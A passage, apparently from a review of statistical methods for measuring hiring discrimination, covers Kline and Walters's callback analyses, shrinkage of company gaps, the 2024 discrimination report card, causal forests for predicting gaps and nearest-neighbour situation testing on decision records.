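| Arceo-Gomez and Campos-Vazquez | 799 | 8 | About 3 points in favour of women | 17.8 points | 21% |

In each experiment, the gap varies so much between jobs that the average describes few of them. The two later experiments had enough applications of one kind per job to show that the distribution is lopsided, with little discrimination at most jobs and heavy discrimination at a few. In Mexico City, employers discriminated against men in at least 14 percent of jobs and against women in at least 6 percent.

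Researchers can learn quite a lot from a single job's replies once they know the population. Among jobs in the Nunley experiment that called two White applicants and neither of two Black ones, an estimated 85 percent at least discriminated against Black applicants. The figure for Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment is 72 percent. An employer that treats applicants equally in so small a sample may still discriminate. At least 21 percent of the jobs that called all four of Bertrand and Mullainathan's applicants had different callback probabilities for the two races.

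### Where the 17 percent comes from

Kline and Walters's best-known estimate is that only 17 percent of employers discriminate by race. They counted each job as a separate employer instead of grouping jobs by company. They reached this figure in two ways, both using the Nunley data.

At least 36 percent of jobs had different callback probabilities for the two races, including at least 15 percent that favoured Black names. But the evidence that any job favoured Black names was not statistically significant. If those cases are due to chance, at least 17 percent of jobs discriminated against Black applicants.

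The second model is simpler and has only two types of job: one ignores race, and the other reduces every Black applicant's odds of a callback by the same factor. This model also puts 17 percent of jobs in the discriminating type, but with a factor of more than fifty. If half of the White applicants to such a job got callbacks, only about 2 percent of the Black applicants would. A job where 12 percent of White applicants and 10 percent of Black applicants get callbacks fits neither type well, but has to be classed as one or the other. So the 17 percent is best read as the share of jobs that almost entirely exclude Black applicants, and it doesn't measure milder discrimination.

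Kline and Walters repeat the 17 percent and 85 percent figures in the published abstract. The published supplement shows that the minimum share of jobs with any racial difference depends somewhat on the grid used to search for it, ranging from 27 to 41 percent across the grids they tried. Their preferred estimate moved only from 35.8 percent in the working paper to 36.1 percent, though it was still falling slightly as they made the grid finer.

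### False accusations and missed cases

A regulator could investigate every job whose probability of discrimination is above some threshold. With a lower threshold, the regulator catches more discriminators but also investigates more innocent employers. Kline and Walters used the two-type model to calculate this trade-off for different experiments.

With two White and two Black applications per job, an 80 percent threshold for the probability of discrimination produces almost no false accusations but detects almost no discriminating jobs. A conventional test at the 1 percent level would lead to more investigations, but most would be mistaken, because it amounts to investigating jobs with only a 33 percent probability of discrimination. With five applications from each group, the 80 percent threshold detects about 7.5 percent of discriminating jobs and flags fewer than 0.2 percent of jobs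 that don't discriminate. It detects almost 10 percent if the five Black applicants are well qualified and the five White applicants are weak, because still preferring the White applicants is stronger evidence of discrimination. The published abstract gives the same range, 7 to 10 percent, and the same limit on false positives.

In a sample of 1,000 jobs, employers would discriminate when filling 170. The regulator would catch between 12 and 17 of these, miss more than 150, and wrongly investigate one or two of the other 830. Kline and Walters conclude that regulators could reliably monitor illegal discrimination this way. Most of the accusations would be correct, but "reliably" is too strong for a method that would miss most of the discrimination.

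The method misses so many because most employers call back very few applicants. In the fitted model, the median job calls back fewer than 1 percent of White applicants with an average résumé. Ten applications to such a job will nearly always get no callbacks, whatever the employer thinks of Black applicants.

These detection rates assume that the regulator knows G and that the two-type model describes it correctly. Kline and Walters also considered a cautious regulator who knows only the moments from the experiment and chooses the threshold that performs best under the worst G that fits those moments. That regulator would raise the threshold on the model's probabilities from 80 to 83 percent and investigate only slightly fewer jobs. For more aggressive regulators, such as one with a threshold of 40 percent, the worst case is much worse than under the two-type model.

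### How uncertain the probabilities are

The two methods disagree about the most suspicious replies. Under the two-type model, employers discriminate in 62 percent of the jobs for which they call two White applicants and no Black ones. The other method puts the minimum at 85 percent for the same replies in the same experiment. Since the two-type model fits the data well, that minimum must itself be uncertain.

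Gu, Ignatiadis and Shaikh (2025), in *Reasonable Uncertainty*, examined this problem using the Mexican data. Kline and Walters had found the distribution whose predicted callback frequencies came closest to the observed ones, and then treated those predictions as exact when they calculated the minimum. But a different sample of 799 jobs would have produced different frequencies. Gu and colleagues therefore also allowed distributions whose predictions missed the observed frequencies by an amount that chance could easily explain. They took the lowest probability of discrimination that any of these distributions permitted, which gives the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval. Two other statistical methods gave similar answers:

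| Callbacks from four women and four men | Minimum probability of discrimination against men, Kline and Walters | Lower end of the 95% interval, Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One woman, no men | 74% | 1–2% |
| Four women, no men | 97% | 88–92% |

For an employer that called one woman and no men, the interval runs from almost zero to above 74 percent, so the data provide almost no evidence about whether it discriminates. The finding for an employer that called four women and no men is robust.

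The difference comes from how much each result depends on G. When an employer who ignores sex makes a single call, it goes to a woman half the time, so the 74 percent came almost entirely from the estimated behaviour of other employers, and small errors in that estimate changed it greatly. If an employer who ignores sex calls four of the eight applicants, all four will be women only once in 70 cases, so the replies are strong evidence on their own. Gu and colleagues did not recalculate the American results, but by the same reasoning the 85 percent deserves caution. An employer who ignores race and calls two of four applicants will choose the White pair one time in six, so calls to that pair are much weaker evidence than calls to four women.

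Gu and colleagues also object to estimating the probability that p_w and p_b differ, because it does not measure how much they differ. If every employer favoured men by a ten-billionth, the probability of discrimination would be 100 percent, although nobody would ever notice the effect. This probability is arguably the right target under a law that forbids discrimination of any size, but a regulator with limited staff would want to know where the gaps are large.

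The paper's alternative is to estimate the odds that an employer would call more women than men, rather than more men than women, if researchers sent it four more applications from each sex. For an employer that had called four women and no men, the lower end of the interval for these odds is between 8.5 to 1 and 17 to 1, depending on the method. For one that had called one woman and no men, the lower end is below even odds, so the evidence does not show which sex the employer would favour.

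### Shrinking a company's gap

A company that received hundreds of applications poses an easier problem. Kline and colleagues' experiment with large American employers sent about 770 applications to each company, roughly 385 under each group of names. Employers contacted about 25 percent of the White applicants and 23 percent of the Black applicants. If the replies were independent, the standard error of one company's gap would be

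√(0.25 × 0.75 / 385 + 0.23 × 0.77 / 385) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 percentage points. The true gaps have a standard deviation of only 1.9 points, so most of the variation in the measured gaps is noise. A company with an unusually large measured gap probably does discriminate more than average, but it was probably also unlucky.

Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each measured gap towards the average. If both the true gaps and the errors follow a normal distribution, the best estimate is

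estimate = average + weight × (measured gap − average)

weight = 1.9² / (1.9² + 3.1²) ≈ 0.27

Each company's estimate gives about a quarter of the weight to its own result and the rest to the average gap of 2.1 points. A company with a measured gap of 8 points therefore has an estimated gap of 3.7 points. If the measured gap is −2 points, apparently in favour of Black applicants, the estimate is 1 point in favour of White applicants. Each estimate still has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A company would have to be sent around 2,000 applications before its own result deserved as much weight as the average.

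The actual errors are somewhat smaller than 3.1 points because White and Black applicants applied to the same vacancies, so differences between vacancies partly cancel out. Kline, Rose and Walters (2024), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, reanalysed the experiment using proportional gaps, which compare the two contact rates as a ratio. The average standard error was 0.104 and the true standard deviation was 0.069, which gives a weight of about 0.31.

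The simple formula also assumes that a company's true gap is unrelated to the precision of its estimate. In this experiment, companies with noisier estimates tended to have larger gaps, so the formula shrank those companies' gaps too much. Ranking companies by the shrunken gaps was less accurate than ranking them by the raw ones. Kline and colleagues therefore allowed the typical gap to rise with the standard error and estimated the shape of G instead of assuming a normal curve. They could estimate G because an average over hundreds of applications has roughly normal errors of known size, so they could remove the noise and recover the underlying distribution.

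Researchers can also test whether a company discriminates at all, rather than estimate how much. In their original analysis, Kline and colleagues flagged 23 of the 108 companies for discriminating against Black applicants. They limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged companies that don't discriminate, to 5 percent, so about 22 of the 23 should be discriminating. The 23 companies accounted for an estimated 40 percent of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination.

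The same procedure flagged only one company for discriminating against men and none for discriminating against women, although the gaps by sex varied more between companies. Fewer companies seem to discriminate by sex, so each one starts with a lower probability of discriminating and needs stronger evidence to be flagged. In the working paper, Kline and colleagues described the results as "systemic illegal discrimination". In the revised abstract, they still reported the 23 companies but wrote only of discrimination against distinctively Black names.

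### The report card

The 2024 paper named the companies for the first time and graded 97 of them. It left out eleven that had contacted too few applicants or had too few sampled jobs for a reliable ratio.

The grades come from comparing every pair of companies. For each pair, Kline and colleagues estimated the probability, π, that the first discriminates more than the second. They then treated the comparison as a bet. Ranking the pair correctly earns λ points, ranking it the wrong way round costs 1 point, and calling it a tie earns nothing. Placing the first company below the second is worthwhile only if

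λπ − (1 − π) > 0, or π > 1 / (1 + λ)

They chose λ = 0.25, which makes the penalty for a wrong ranking four times the reward for a right one. They would therefore rank a pair only if they were at least 80 percent sure of the order.

Applying this rule to each pair separately can produce contradictory grades. Suppose there is a 92 percent probability that company A discriminates more than C, but only a 76 percent probability that A discriminates more than B, and the same for B and C. The rule would give A the same grade as B, and B the same grade as C, but A a worse grade than C. An optimisation program resolves these conflicts by choosing the consistent set of grades with the highest expected score.

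Kline and colleagues first tried the method on the experiment's 76 first names, where they knew which race each name was meant to signal. Using only the contact rates, the method sorted the names into two grades. The better grade had 35 white and 18 Black names, and the worse grade had 3 white and 20 Black names. The method thus recovered much of the racial division, although it put nearly half of the Black names in the better grade.

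For the companies, they produced one report card from each company's own results and another that also used its industry:

| | Company results only | With industry |
|---|---|---|
| Number of grades | 3 | 4 |
| Companies with the worst grade | 2 | 9 |
| Companies with the best grade | 14 | 11 |
| Average contact gap, worst grade | 24% | 23% |
| Average contact gap, best grade | 3% | 3% |
| Expected share of all pairs ranked the wrong way round | 3.9% | 5.6% |
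| Expected correlation with the true ranking | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The error rates look low partly because pairs of companies with the same grade never count as errors. On the first card, 81 of the 97 companies share the middle grade, and only 1,324 of the 4,656 possible pairs have different grades. An error rate of 3.9 percent of all pairs means about 180 mistakes, or about one in seven of the pairs with different grades. Most of these mistakes involve neighbouring grades. Fewer than 1 percent of comparisons between the best and worst grades are expected to be wrong.

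Giving every company its own rank would be more informative, with an expected correlation of 0.46 even without industry data, but it would put 27 percent of pairs in the wrong order. The choice of λ depends on how bad we judge it to be to wrong a company, which cannot be determined from the data. A job seeker might accept more errors for a finer ranking, while a company's lawyers would want fewer.

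### What naming companies implies

On the first card, the two companies with the worst grade were Genuine Parts, which owns the Napa car-parts chain, and the car dealer AutoNation. AutoNation had the largest measured gap of all 97 companies, and Genuine Parts had the sixth largest. But AutoNation's gap was measured less precisely, so its estimate shrank more, and Genuine Parts ranked worst. The best-ranked company was Charter, the cable operator that owns the Spectrum brand.

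Kline and colleagues stress that the grades do not establish that any company broke the law. The legal standing of evidence from fictitious applicants is unsettled. They hope that publicity will bring change faster than enforcement, as employees, customers and managers respond to the results. Regulators could also use the grades to decide whom to investigate, particularly as 63 of the 97 companies are federal contractors, which have stricter obligations. The grades describe entry-level hiring between 2019 and 2021, and a company may have changed its practices since.

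Readers could easily misunderstand the card. Many companies have the middle grade because their results are too noisy to place them elsewhere, but a reader could take it as a finding of moderate discrimination. The card also shows a 95 percent interval for each company's gap, and every interval lies above zero because Kline and colleagues' model assumes that no company favours Black applicants. The assumption is reasonable for the group as a whole, since chance could explain the 21 measured gaps that were negative. But someone looking up a single company could mistake its interval for proof that the company discriminates.

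Disney illustrates the risk of using industry data. Its measured gap slightly favoured Black applicants, but the standard error was very large, and Disney received the middle grade on the first card. The Disney jobs in the experiment were mainly in its shops, and the retail category had large gaps, so Disney received the worst grade on the second card.

Kline and colleagues acknowledge that using industry makes the grades more accurate on average but can make them worse for companies unlike the rest of their industry. An employer who practises statistical discrimination could defend judging applicants by their group in the same way. Using industry also creates a practical problem for anyone who trains a model on these estimates, because a model that takes industry as an input will partly relearn a pattern the researchers built into them.

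How much this matters depends on what happens to the employers. If 99 percent of employers with a certain pattern of replies discriminate, a regulator that audits all of them wastes only 1 percent of its effort. The innocent 1 percent can tolerate an audit, but they might also face a fine or a boycott. For sanctions against individual firms, Gu and colleagues suggest methods that limit the chance of error for each firm without using evidence from the others. These methods require much stronger evidence from the firm itself, so more employers that discriminate would escape sanctions.

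## Training a model to predict discrimination from the features of a case

The report card on large American employers covers only the companies that researchers tested. To estimate the contact gap at an untested company, a model has to use features that the company shares with tested ones, such as its industry, the jobs it offers and the wording of its advertisements. Researchers never observe the true value of the discrimination function d(x) for any case. But because they assign names at random, they can give each application a score that equals d(x) on average, even though it is wrong for that individual application.

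### Learning from random names

The simplest method is to predict the reply rate for each group of names, for instance with a separate model for each group, and subtract one rate from the other. Random assignment of names makes the two groups comparable even in characteristics nobody recorded, which isn't true of ordinary hiring records.

But subtracting the predictions combines the errors of both models. Suppose employers reply to 25 percent of applications with White names and 23 percent of those with Black names, but the models predict 26 and 22 percent. Each model is off by one percentage point, so the estimated gap is four points instead of two.

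Researchers can instead train a single model on the gap itself. Let Y be 1 if the employer replies and 0 if not, and suppose each application has an equal chance of a White name (group A) or a Black name (group B). Give every application a new score, T, called the transformed outcome, which equals +2Y for a White name and −2Y for a Black name. Writing E for the average,

E[T | x] = ½ × E[2Y | x, A] + ½ × E[−2Y | x, B]

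= P(Y = 1 | x, A) − P(Y = 1 | x, B) = d(x)

If employers reply to 12 percent of applications with White names and 10 percent of those with Black names, then 6 percent of all applications score +2, 5 percent score −2 and the rest score 0. The average score is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, the true gap. A model that minimises squared error learns the average of its target for each x, so a model trained on T learns d(x).

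The multiplier of 2 is correct only for a 50/50 split. If a share e of the applications belongs to group A, the scores are Y/e for group A and −Y/(1 − e) for the other group. In an experiment where a third of the applicants are young and the rest older, the scores would be +3Y for young applicants and −1.5Y for older ones.

The transformed outcome also makes it possible to compare models. For any model f that doesn't use the held-out applications (those set aside from training),

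E[(T − f(x))²] = E[(d(x) − f(x))²] + E[(T − d(x))²]

The last term is the noise in T, and it is the same for every model. So if one model has a lower average error than another on enough held-out applications, its predictions are closer to the true gaps, even though nobody has observed a true gap.

### Causal forests and neural networks

Stefan Wager and Susan Athey developed a widely used method, the causal forest, in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015). A forest is an average of many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases into small groups, called leaves, using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the job is in retail. The questions in a causal tree separate cases with a large gap in reply rates between groups of applicants from cases with a small gap, whereas those in an ordinary tree separate employers who often reply from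 employers who rarely do.

Suppose employers in Dallas reply to 35 percent of applications with White names and 33 percent of those with Black names, while employers in Boston reply to 15 and 13 percent. An ordinary tree would split the data by city because the reply rates differ, but that split would not help a causal tree, since the gap is two points in both cities. If retailers reply to 26 and 21 percent and offices to 25 and 24 percent, a causal tree would split by sector because the gaps differ, even though the two sectors' overall reply rates are nearly the same. *On Track for Retirement?* (2020), which used a forest of 2,000 trees, gives the usual rule, which is to choose the split that maximizes the variation in estimated effects between leaves, minus a penalty for variance within them.

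Some of the differences a tree finds will be due to luck, so Wager and Athey's method uses half of each tree's data to choose the questions and the other half to estimate the effect in each leaf. In their simulations, where the true effects were known, the forests did much better than averaging over similar cases, especially when many features were irrelevant.

Some experiments also change the odds of assignment from one batch to the next. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (2026), a randomised study of 23,549 people claiming unemployment benefits, trained a separate forest on each weekly batch. Correspondence tests that run in waves could do the same, but each forest would have less data.

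A neural network can estimate the gap with two outputs, the average reply rate for the two groups, m(x), and the gap, d(x). Let s be +1 for a White name and −1 for a Black name. The predicted chance of a reply is

m(x) + s × d(x) / 2

and training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and Y. With reply rates of 12 and 10 percent, m is 0.11 and d is 0.02. Both outputs use the same early layers, so whatever the network learns about jobs from the overall pattern of replies can also help it estimate the gap. Researchers can also penalise variation in the gap output alone (a form of regularisation), so that the network predicts the same gap everywhere unless the data give it a good reason not to.

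This network is equivalent to one trained on 2s(Y − m(x)), a less noisy version of the transformed outcome. Subtracting m(x) doesn't change the average, because s is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

### What depth adds

Extra layers help little when x is a short list of résumé features. In *The Illusion of Fairness* (2026), Sariola, Button and colleagues trained a random forest and a neural network with three hidden layers on data from a large age-discrimination experiment. The forest scored an application that got a callback higher than one that didn't about 58 percent of the time, and the network did so 59 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. These figures are for predicting callbacks, which is much easier than predicting gaps.

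Depth should be more useful when x includes text or pictures. The word "energetic" in an advertisement may describe the product or the person the company wants, and a network can use the surrounding words to tell which. There is some evidence that the wording of advertisements helps predict discrimination. *Does Ageist Language in Job Ads Predict Age Discrimination in Hiring?* (Burn, Button and colleagues, 2022) measured how closely the wording of job advertisements matched stereotypes about older workers' health, personality and skills. Language related to each of the three sometimes predicted discrimination against older men. Braun and colleagues found smaller gaps in occupations whose advertisements more often mention tests, certifications or background checks.

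*Stereotypes of older workers and perceived ageism in job ads* suggests that enforcement agencies could look for age-stereotyped language in job ads to find employers who are more likely to discriminate. Its experiment showed that readers perceive this language as biased against older people, which is weaker evidence of discrimination than a difference in callbacks.

In these studies, researchers decided in advance what kind of language to look for. A network would have to learn from the replies which language matters, and no correspondence test is large enough to train a language network from scratch. The practical approach is to use a network already trained on other text to turn each advertisement into a list of numbers, then train only a small final layer on the experiment's data. Researchers could treat photographs of flats the same way. They would also have to watch for advertisements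 that reveal the company's identity, since a network could memorise the gaps at particular companies and appear to have learned something about language.

### How little of the variation a perfect model explains

The figures from Kline and colleagues' experiment with 108 large employers show how hard the task is. Employers contacted about 24 percent of applicants. T² is 4 when the employer makes contact and 0 otherwise, and the average of T is 0.021, so

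variance of T = 4 × 0.24 − 0.021² ≈ 0.96

The true gaps at these companies have a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, or a variance of 0.019² ≈ 0.00036. A model that knew every company's true gap would therefore explain

0.00036 / 0.96 ≈ 0.0004

or about 0.04 percent of the variance in T. Subtracting the average contact rate first reduces the variance to about 0.73 and raises the share to 0.05 percent. For most prediction problems, a model that explained so little would be worthless, but here it would be perfect.

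These figures cover only differences between companies. Gaps between individual jobs can vary much more, with a standard deviation of 10.2 points in John Nunley and colleagues' experiment with new graduates. A model that predicted the gap at each of those jobs exactly would explain around 1.6 percent of the variance. But it could learn those gaps only if x described what made the jobs different, and much of the difference may depend on who happened to read the applications.

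With so much noise, a model can easily appear to succeed. In a training set of n applications, a feature unrelated to discrimination will seem to explain about 1/n of the variance. With 10,000 applications, four such features would seem to explain as much variance as knowing every company's gap exactly. A large network could memorise every score. It would then predict a gap of 200 percentage points for every White-named application that got a reply, even though no gap can exceed 100.

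Testing on held-out applications reveals this kind of overfitting, but it takes many of them to show that a good model works. The table gives the number needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation between predicted gaps and T at the 5 percent significance level, assuming that the true gaps are normally distributed and replies are independent.

| Share of the variation between companies that the model captures | Share of the variance of T explained | True difference between the fifths with the largest and smallest predicted gaps | Held-out applications needed |
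|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.038% | 5.3 points | 21,000 |
| 58% | 0.022% | 4.1 points | 36,000 |
| 25% | 0.009% | 2.7 points | 83,000 |

Kline and colleagues estimate that industry explains 58 percent of the variation in racial gaps, so confirming even a model that recovered the whole industry pattern would take 36,000 applications. Confirming a model that captured a quarter of the variation would take about as many applications as they sent in their entire experiment, leaving none for training. Subtracting the average contact rate reduces the number of applications needed in each case by about a quarter. Comparing applications to the same vacancy can also help, because it removes some of the differences between vacancies.

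### Small and intersecting groups

Estimates for combinations of characteristics are even noisier. Six yes-or-no features would divide 83,000 applications into 64 groups of about 1,300, with about 650 applications under names associated with each race. The standard error of the racial gap in each group would be 2.4 points, which is larger than the average gap.

Adding up a separate effect for each characteristic already fails for race and sex, and it seems to fail for race and sexual orientation too. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, White applicants who listed an LGBTQ club lost 1.6 points, while Black applicants who did so lost nothing. This difference eliminated the racial gap among applicants who listed such a club.

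The finding is uncertain because fewer than a tenth of the résumés listed an LGBTQ club, so the racial gap among them has a standard error of about one point. Kline and colleagues also looked at interactions between race and several other characteristics. A joint test suggests chance is unlikely to explain all of them (p = 0.035), but it doesn't establish which ones are real.

The same problem affects occupations. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Braun and colleagues put the gap between White men and Black men at 5.1 points in management and 1.7 points in office and administrative support. They estimate that callbacks in management are 18 to 28 percent lower for the affected groups, compared with 28 to 43 percent in an earlier version. Management accounts for a tenth of the 36,880 applications, or about 600 for each of the six combinations of ethnicity and sex if they were equally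 common. The 5.1-point gap would then have a standard error of around two points, and by the same rough calculation, chance could explain the difference between the gaps in the two occupations.

The usual remedy is to shrink each small group's estimate towards a prediction based on larger groups, as researchers do with the gaps of individual firms. This makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it hides the groups whose treatment is most unusual. If employers discriminated severely against older Black women and only mildly against everyone else, a heavily penalised model would estimate a moderate gap for every group.

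### Checking predictions against new replies

Researchers have to decide which data to hold out for testing before they train a model. If they hold out single applications at random, the training data will include other replies from the same recruiter, and the model can score well by memorising that recruiter's habits. They should therefore keep all applications to a vacancy in the same split, and if the model is meant for new companies, all applications to a company.

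They can then sort the held-out cases by predicted gap, divide them into bands and compare the two groups' actual reply rates in each band. This checks whether larger predicted gaps go with larger measured ones and whether the sizes match (calibration). For example, a model might predict gaps of 1, 5 and 9 percentage points in three bands whose true gaps are 1.5, 2 and 2.5. It would be useful for deciding where to send investigators but would badly overstate the discrimination in the top two bands. With 20,000 held-out applications in five bands, each measured gap would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the check could catch only large errors.

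Researchers can use the data more efficiently by estimating a single slope, regressing the held-out values of T on the predicted gaps. A slope of 1 means differences between predictions match differences between true gaps on average, and a slope near zero means the predictions don't help tell cases apart.

Kline and colleagues ran a check of this kind using each company's own results. They compared the company's racial gap in one wave of the experiment with its average gap in the other waves, and found a slope of 0.36. If a company's gap in the other waves was 10 points above average, its predicted gap in the wave left out was only 3.6 points above average. The raw gaps were clearly informative, but as predictions they were almost three times too spread out. The slope was 0.46 for gaps by sex and statistically insignificant for gaps by age, so a model of age discrimination would have much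 less to learn from the same experiment.

With noise this heavy, the result also depends on which cases are held out. Chernozhukov, Demirer, Duflo and colleagues (2025) recommend splitting the data many times, training and testing the model on each split, and taking the median of the p-values and of the ends of the confidence intervals. They prove that this is less risky than relying on one split, and demonstrate the method on an experiment that encouraged immunisation in India. The method also stops researchers from trying several splits and reporting only the best result.

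### What published models have found

The LinkedIn experiment is one of the few correspondence tests analyzed with a causal forest. Evsyukova and colleagues trained the forest on details of each user's public CV and home county. A user's sex and age were the best predictors of the gap, in line with the simpler comparisons. The forest also estimated larger gaps in counties with low economic connectedness, meaning fewer friendships between richer and poorer people.

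The forest predicted that 91 percent of users would favour White profiles, but the share who actually discriminate may differ, because each prediction is an average for users with similar features, and individuals within such a group may behave quite differently. The percentage also depends on how strongly the forest smooths its estimates. The average gap is about three points, so a forest that found no differences between users would predict a gap against Black profiles for all of them. The regressions that match the forest's results for sex and age used the same replies, so they are not an independent test of its predictions.

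Sariola and colleagues predicted the age gap in callbacks for individual applications. Their data came from an experiment that sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19 percent of applicants aged around 30 and 14 percent of those aged around 50 or 65. The researchers trained a random forest on these replies, predicted each applicant's chance of a callback as a younger and as an older applicant, and calculated the difference.

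They used the predicted gaps to "repair" the data by moving callbacks from some younger applicants to some older ones until the two groups' callback rates were equal. In the full dataset, this would mean changing about 400 decisions in each direction. They then tested hiring algorithms against the repaired answers. A common method of balancing the training data had seemed to remove the bias against older applicants, but the bias remained when measured on the repaired data. Training on repaired data as well reduced it by 60 percent.

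The experiment shows that about 400 decisions in each direction need to change, but the predicted gaps alone determine which ones. Sariola and colleagues tested how well their models predict held-out callbacks but did not report a similar test for the gaps. Their forest had only 50 trees and allowed leaves with a single application, so its predicted gaps are probably very noisy. The published algorithm also gives callbacks to the older applicants with the smallest predicted benefit from being younger, although its stated aim requires choosing those with the largest. The same procedure repaired both the training and the test data, so part of the 60 percent improvement may only reflect that overlap.

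Neither study has shown that its predicted differences match those in replies the model was not trained on. The best evidence that gaps are predictable at all comes from Kline and colleagues' comparison between waves, which needed earlier tests of the same company but no machine learning.

### New cities, years and occupations

Predicting well on held-out data from the same experiment also doesn't guarantee that a model will predict well elsewhere. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, criticise machine-learning researchers for relying on such tests when the people or places of interest may differ from those in the data. Holding out whole cities, years or occupations is a more demanding test. However, an experiment in 11 cities provides only 11 trials of whether a model works in a new city, however many applications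 the researchers send.

Several patterns found in one experiment have not appeared in another. In an experiment in New York and New Jersey, Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr found that the racial make-up of a neighbourhood predicted the contact gap. Kline and colleagues found no such relationship across the United States. An earlier experiment by András Tilcsik found that listing an LGBTQ organisation lowered applicants' contact rate by 4.2 percentage points, and Kline and colleagues' data rule out an average effect that large. These differences could reflect changes over time, but the experiments also covered different employers.

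Gaps by sex also vary between settings. Galos and Coppock (2023) combined hiring experiments from countries including Australia, Germany and Spain. Employers favoured women in some experiments and men in others. Some of that variation is probably sampling error, but some may be predictable, because Braun and colleagues cite Australian and Swedish experiments in which women did better in mostly female occupations. A model that took an occupation's sex ratio as an input might transfer better to new settings than one that learned a separate gap for each country.

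Braun and colleagues' own work suggests how a model might handle an occupation that no one has tested. They use a US government database of job tasks to score how difficult it is to judge applicants for an occupation subjectively (B), which rises with analytical and interpersonal work, and how easily employers can check ability objectively (P), which rises with routine work. The share of the decision that rests on judgement is then

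E = B / (B + P)

An occupation with B = 3 and P = 1 scores 0.75, and one with B = 1 and P = 3 scores 0.25. Their theory predicts larger gaps where E is high, and the experiment's results are broadly consistent with this. In jobs with low scores, the gap between White men and other applicants narrowed by 4.1 points when applicants listed a sales internship and by 3.7 points when they listed programming and data-analysis skills. Neither credential narrowed the gap in jobs with high scores.

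This is better evidence than a simple correlation because the researchers assigned the credentials at random. They could not assign the tasks, though, so low-scoring jobs may differ from high-scoring ones in other ways that matter. The theory also assumes that employers keep relying on their own judgement even when it is less reliable for minority applicants. Employers who corrected for this would weaken or reverse the predicted pattern.

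The two large American experiments both find larger racial gaps in jobs that involve dealing with people. Kline and colleagues also find larger gaps in jobs that require manual skills, but Braun and colleagues' sample includes little manual work. About 94 percent of the advertisements in that sample were for management, business and finance, sales, or office jobs, and it excluded jobs that required a licence or long experience. A model trained on Braun and colleagues' data would still produce estimates for electricians or surgeons, but nothing in the data would support them.

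Dominitz and Manski propose choosing predictions by their worst-case error across all the populations that researchers consider possible. One case they study is a sample that covers only part of the population of interest. Suppose researchers can test 60 percent of employers and find an average gap of 2 points, while the other 40 percent use application systems that exclude fictitious applicants. If the average gap at those employers could be anywhere from −10 to +10 points, the overall average lies between −2.8 and 5.2. The midpoint, 1.2 points, is the prediction with the smallest worst-case error. Testing more of the accessible employers would make the 2-point estimate more precise but leave the eight-point range almost unchanged.

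## Estimating discrimination from records of past decisions

Researchers cannot bring a fictitious defendant before a judge, and some employers' application systems block fictitious applicants. But courts, banks and police forces keep records of millions of decisions about real people, far more than any correspondence test could produce. A model could learn from those records, but race and sex were not randomly assigned in them, so Black and White applicants may also differ in income, schooling or debts.

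*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) describes the traditional approach, which is to fit a regression that includes the protected characteristic and flag discrimination if its coefficient is statistically significant. The coefficient will be wrong if the records omit something that affected the decisions and differs between the groups. Adding more records of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

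*Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination* (Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues, 2015) recounts the best-known example, graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. Men were significantly more likely than women to get in, yet most departments slightly favoured women. Women tended to apply to departments that rejected a larger share of applicants. Suppose one department admits 60 percent of its applicants and another admits 20 percent, regardless of sex. If 80 percent of men and 20 percent of women apply to the first, and the rest apply to the second, the university admits 52 percent of men and 28 percent of women.

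The variable missing from the Berkeley analysis was in the files, but a loan officer who turned someone down because of a vague business plan may not have recorded that reason.

### Situation testing on records

Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, look for matched pairs among people who have already applied. For each member of the protected group, a computer finds the k most similar people inside the group and the k most similar people outside it. The usual distance between two people is the average of their differences on each feature. For a number such as income, the difference is

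|income of first − income of second| / (highest income in the records − lowest income)

and for a category such as occupation, it is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't. The score is then

Δ = (share of the k outsiders with a favourable decision) − (share of the k insiders with a favourable decision)

If Δ exceeds a chosen threshold, the method labels the person as a victim of discrimination. If her neighbours were perfectly comparable, Δ would estimate d(x), the expected difference in treatment for a case like hers.

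Suppose a bank refuses a woman who earns $40,000 and owes $10,000. Incomes in its records run from $20,000 to $60,000 and debts from zero to $20,000. The table lists the applicants most similar to her under each of two versions of the distance.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Decision | Distance | Distance after one rich applicant joins the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | $40,000 | $12,000 | Refused | 0.050 | 0.050 |
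| Woman 2 | $36,000 | $12,000 | Refused | 0.100 | 0.055 |
| Woman 3 | $44,000 | $8,000 | Approved | 0.100 | 0.055 |
| Man 1 | $40,000 | $6,000 | Approved | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Man 2 | $44,000 | $14,000 | Refused | 0.150 | 0.105 |
| Man 3 | $36,000 | $14,000 | Refused | 0.150 | 0.105 |
| Man 4 | $56,000 | $10,000 | Approved | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| Man 5 | $60,000 | $10,000 | Approved | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Man 6 | $56,000 | $12,000 | Approved | 0.250 | 0.070 |

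With k = 3, the nearest men are the first three. The bank approved one of them and one of the three women, so Δ is zero and the method finds no discrimination.

Now someone who earns $420,000 applies. The range of incomes grows from $40,000 to $400,000, so every difference in income counts a tenth as much as before. The men nearest to the woman are now the last three, all of whom the bank approved. Δ rises to 0.67, and the method labels her a victim of discrimination, although neither she nor the bank's treatment of her has changed.

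In this example the second verdict looks wrong because it compares her with much richer men. A researcher could avoid this by giving income more weight, but would then have to justify that weight. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns the weights from data. This avoids arbitrary choices, but if the weights reflect the bank's past decisions, a feature the bank used to exclude people could count as a legitimate difference between them.

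### Matching in bands

Pappadà and Pauli (2022), in *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms*, replace the overall distance with a requirement that people match on every feature, after sorting numbers into bands. Their score for person i is

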